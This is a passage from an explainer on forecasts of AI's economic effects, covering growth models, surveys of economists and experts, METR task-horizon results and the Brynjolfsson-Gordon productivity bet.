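The weak-links model allows for explosive growth. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues as it has in the whole private economy, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that every industry automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the date marks where the model breaks down. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

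Both sides therefore agree that full automation could produce enormous growth, but disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then, on the expectation that automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Past data can't settle how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, because no earlier technology could attempt most of them.

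### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to predict AI's effect on the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records, and the general public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists. It described three levels that AI might reach by 2030.

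| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 14% |

The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, so the groups expect modestly faster growth, though AI may not account for all of the difference.

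If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. The United States last had a decade of faster growth from 1992 to 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists were very unsure about growth in this scenario, giving an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7% in 2050.

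These forecasts cover total output, and productivity could grow faster. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. With a smaller share of adults working, output per worker would grow about half a percentage point a year faster than output per adult.

Economists who expected little change said that new technologies take decades to spread, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population will slow growth. Those with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs.

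Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. This contradicts a common explanation, that economists expect small effects because they underestimate the technology. Two people can both expect AI to outperform every software engineer by 2030 and still disagree about whether GDP will then grow by 2% or 7%.

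Better AI would still change the average forecast a little. Suppose an economist expects 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and 2.3% otherwise (the second figure is invented). Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% increases the overall forecast from about 2.5% to 2.9%.

### How experts rank AI against past technologies

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the industry. In April and May 2026 it asked them how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average probabilities:

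- 35% that AI will be a technology of the century, like electricity.
- 24% that it will be a technology of the millennium, like agriculture.
- 11% that it will rank higher still, with the rise of humans.

Together, the experts gave a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The share of them who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in spring 2026.

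This ranking is consistent with the modest growth forecasts because it measures importance to society, not productivity. Electricity changed almost everything about daily life but added at most about one percentage point a year to American growth in its best decade. Only the two higher ranks seem to require growth that no modern economy has had, and the experts gave those ranks a combined chance of 35%.

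### How good have the forecasts been?

The same panel has already made one forecast that was much too cautious. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would reach on METR's test by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

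The median expert also gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would complete tasks that take people eight hours with 80% reliability. That may already have happened. In November METR found that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week with 50% reliability. Time horizons at 80% reliability have usually been four to six times shorter, which would put these models' horizons at roughly seven to ten hours. However, the November figure comes from a new set of tasks and is less certain.

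The economists in Karger's survey answered before most of this progress, so they may have given the faster scenarios too little probability. Doing half of all week-long tasks on a test falls short of the moderate scenario, which requires AI to do almost all five-day freelance jobs, but AI has until 2030 to reach that level.

Economic forecasts are much harder to score because the predicted effects are so small. Arnon expected AI to add 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, and ordinary swings in the national figures are many times larger. Economists can check the inputs to these forecasts sooner, such as how many firms use AI in their core work and how much time it saves them, after subtracting the time spent checking its output. If half of American firms were using AI in their core work by 2030, the OECD's slow scenario would be wrong, whatever the productivity statistics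 showed.

Erik Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that US nonfarm productivity would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, written by a friend and business partner of Brynjolfsson's, sets out both arguments. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI to affect almost every industry and speed up discovery, after a delay while firms reorganised.

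Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, so he will win if it grows by more than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade.

If he wins, he will have been right about productivity, but not necessarily about the cause. Much of his lead comes from growth that began before ChatGPT was released. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson, also expects him to win. But Rock thinks that any AI effect in today's statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to have had a visible effect.
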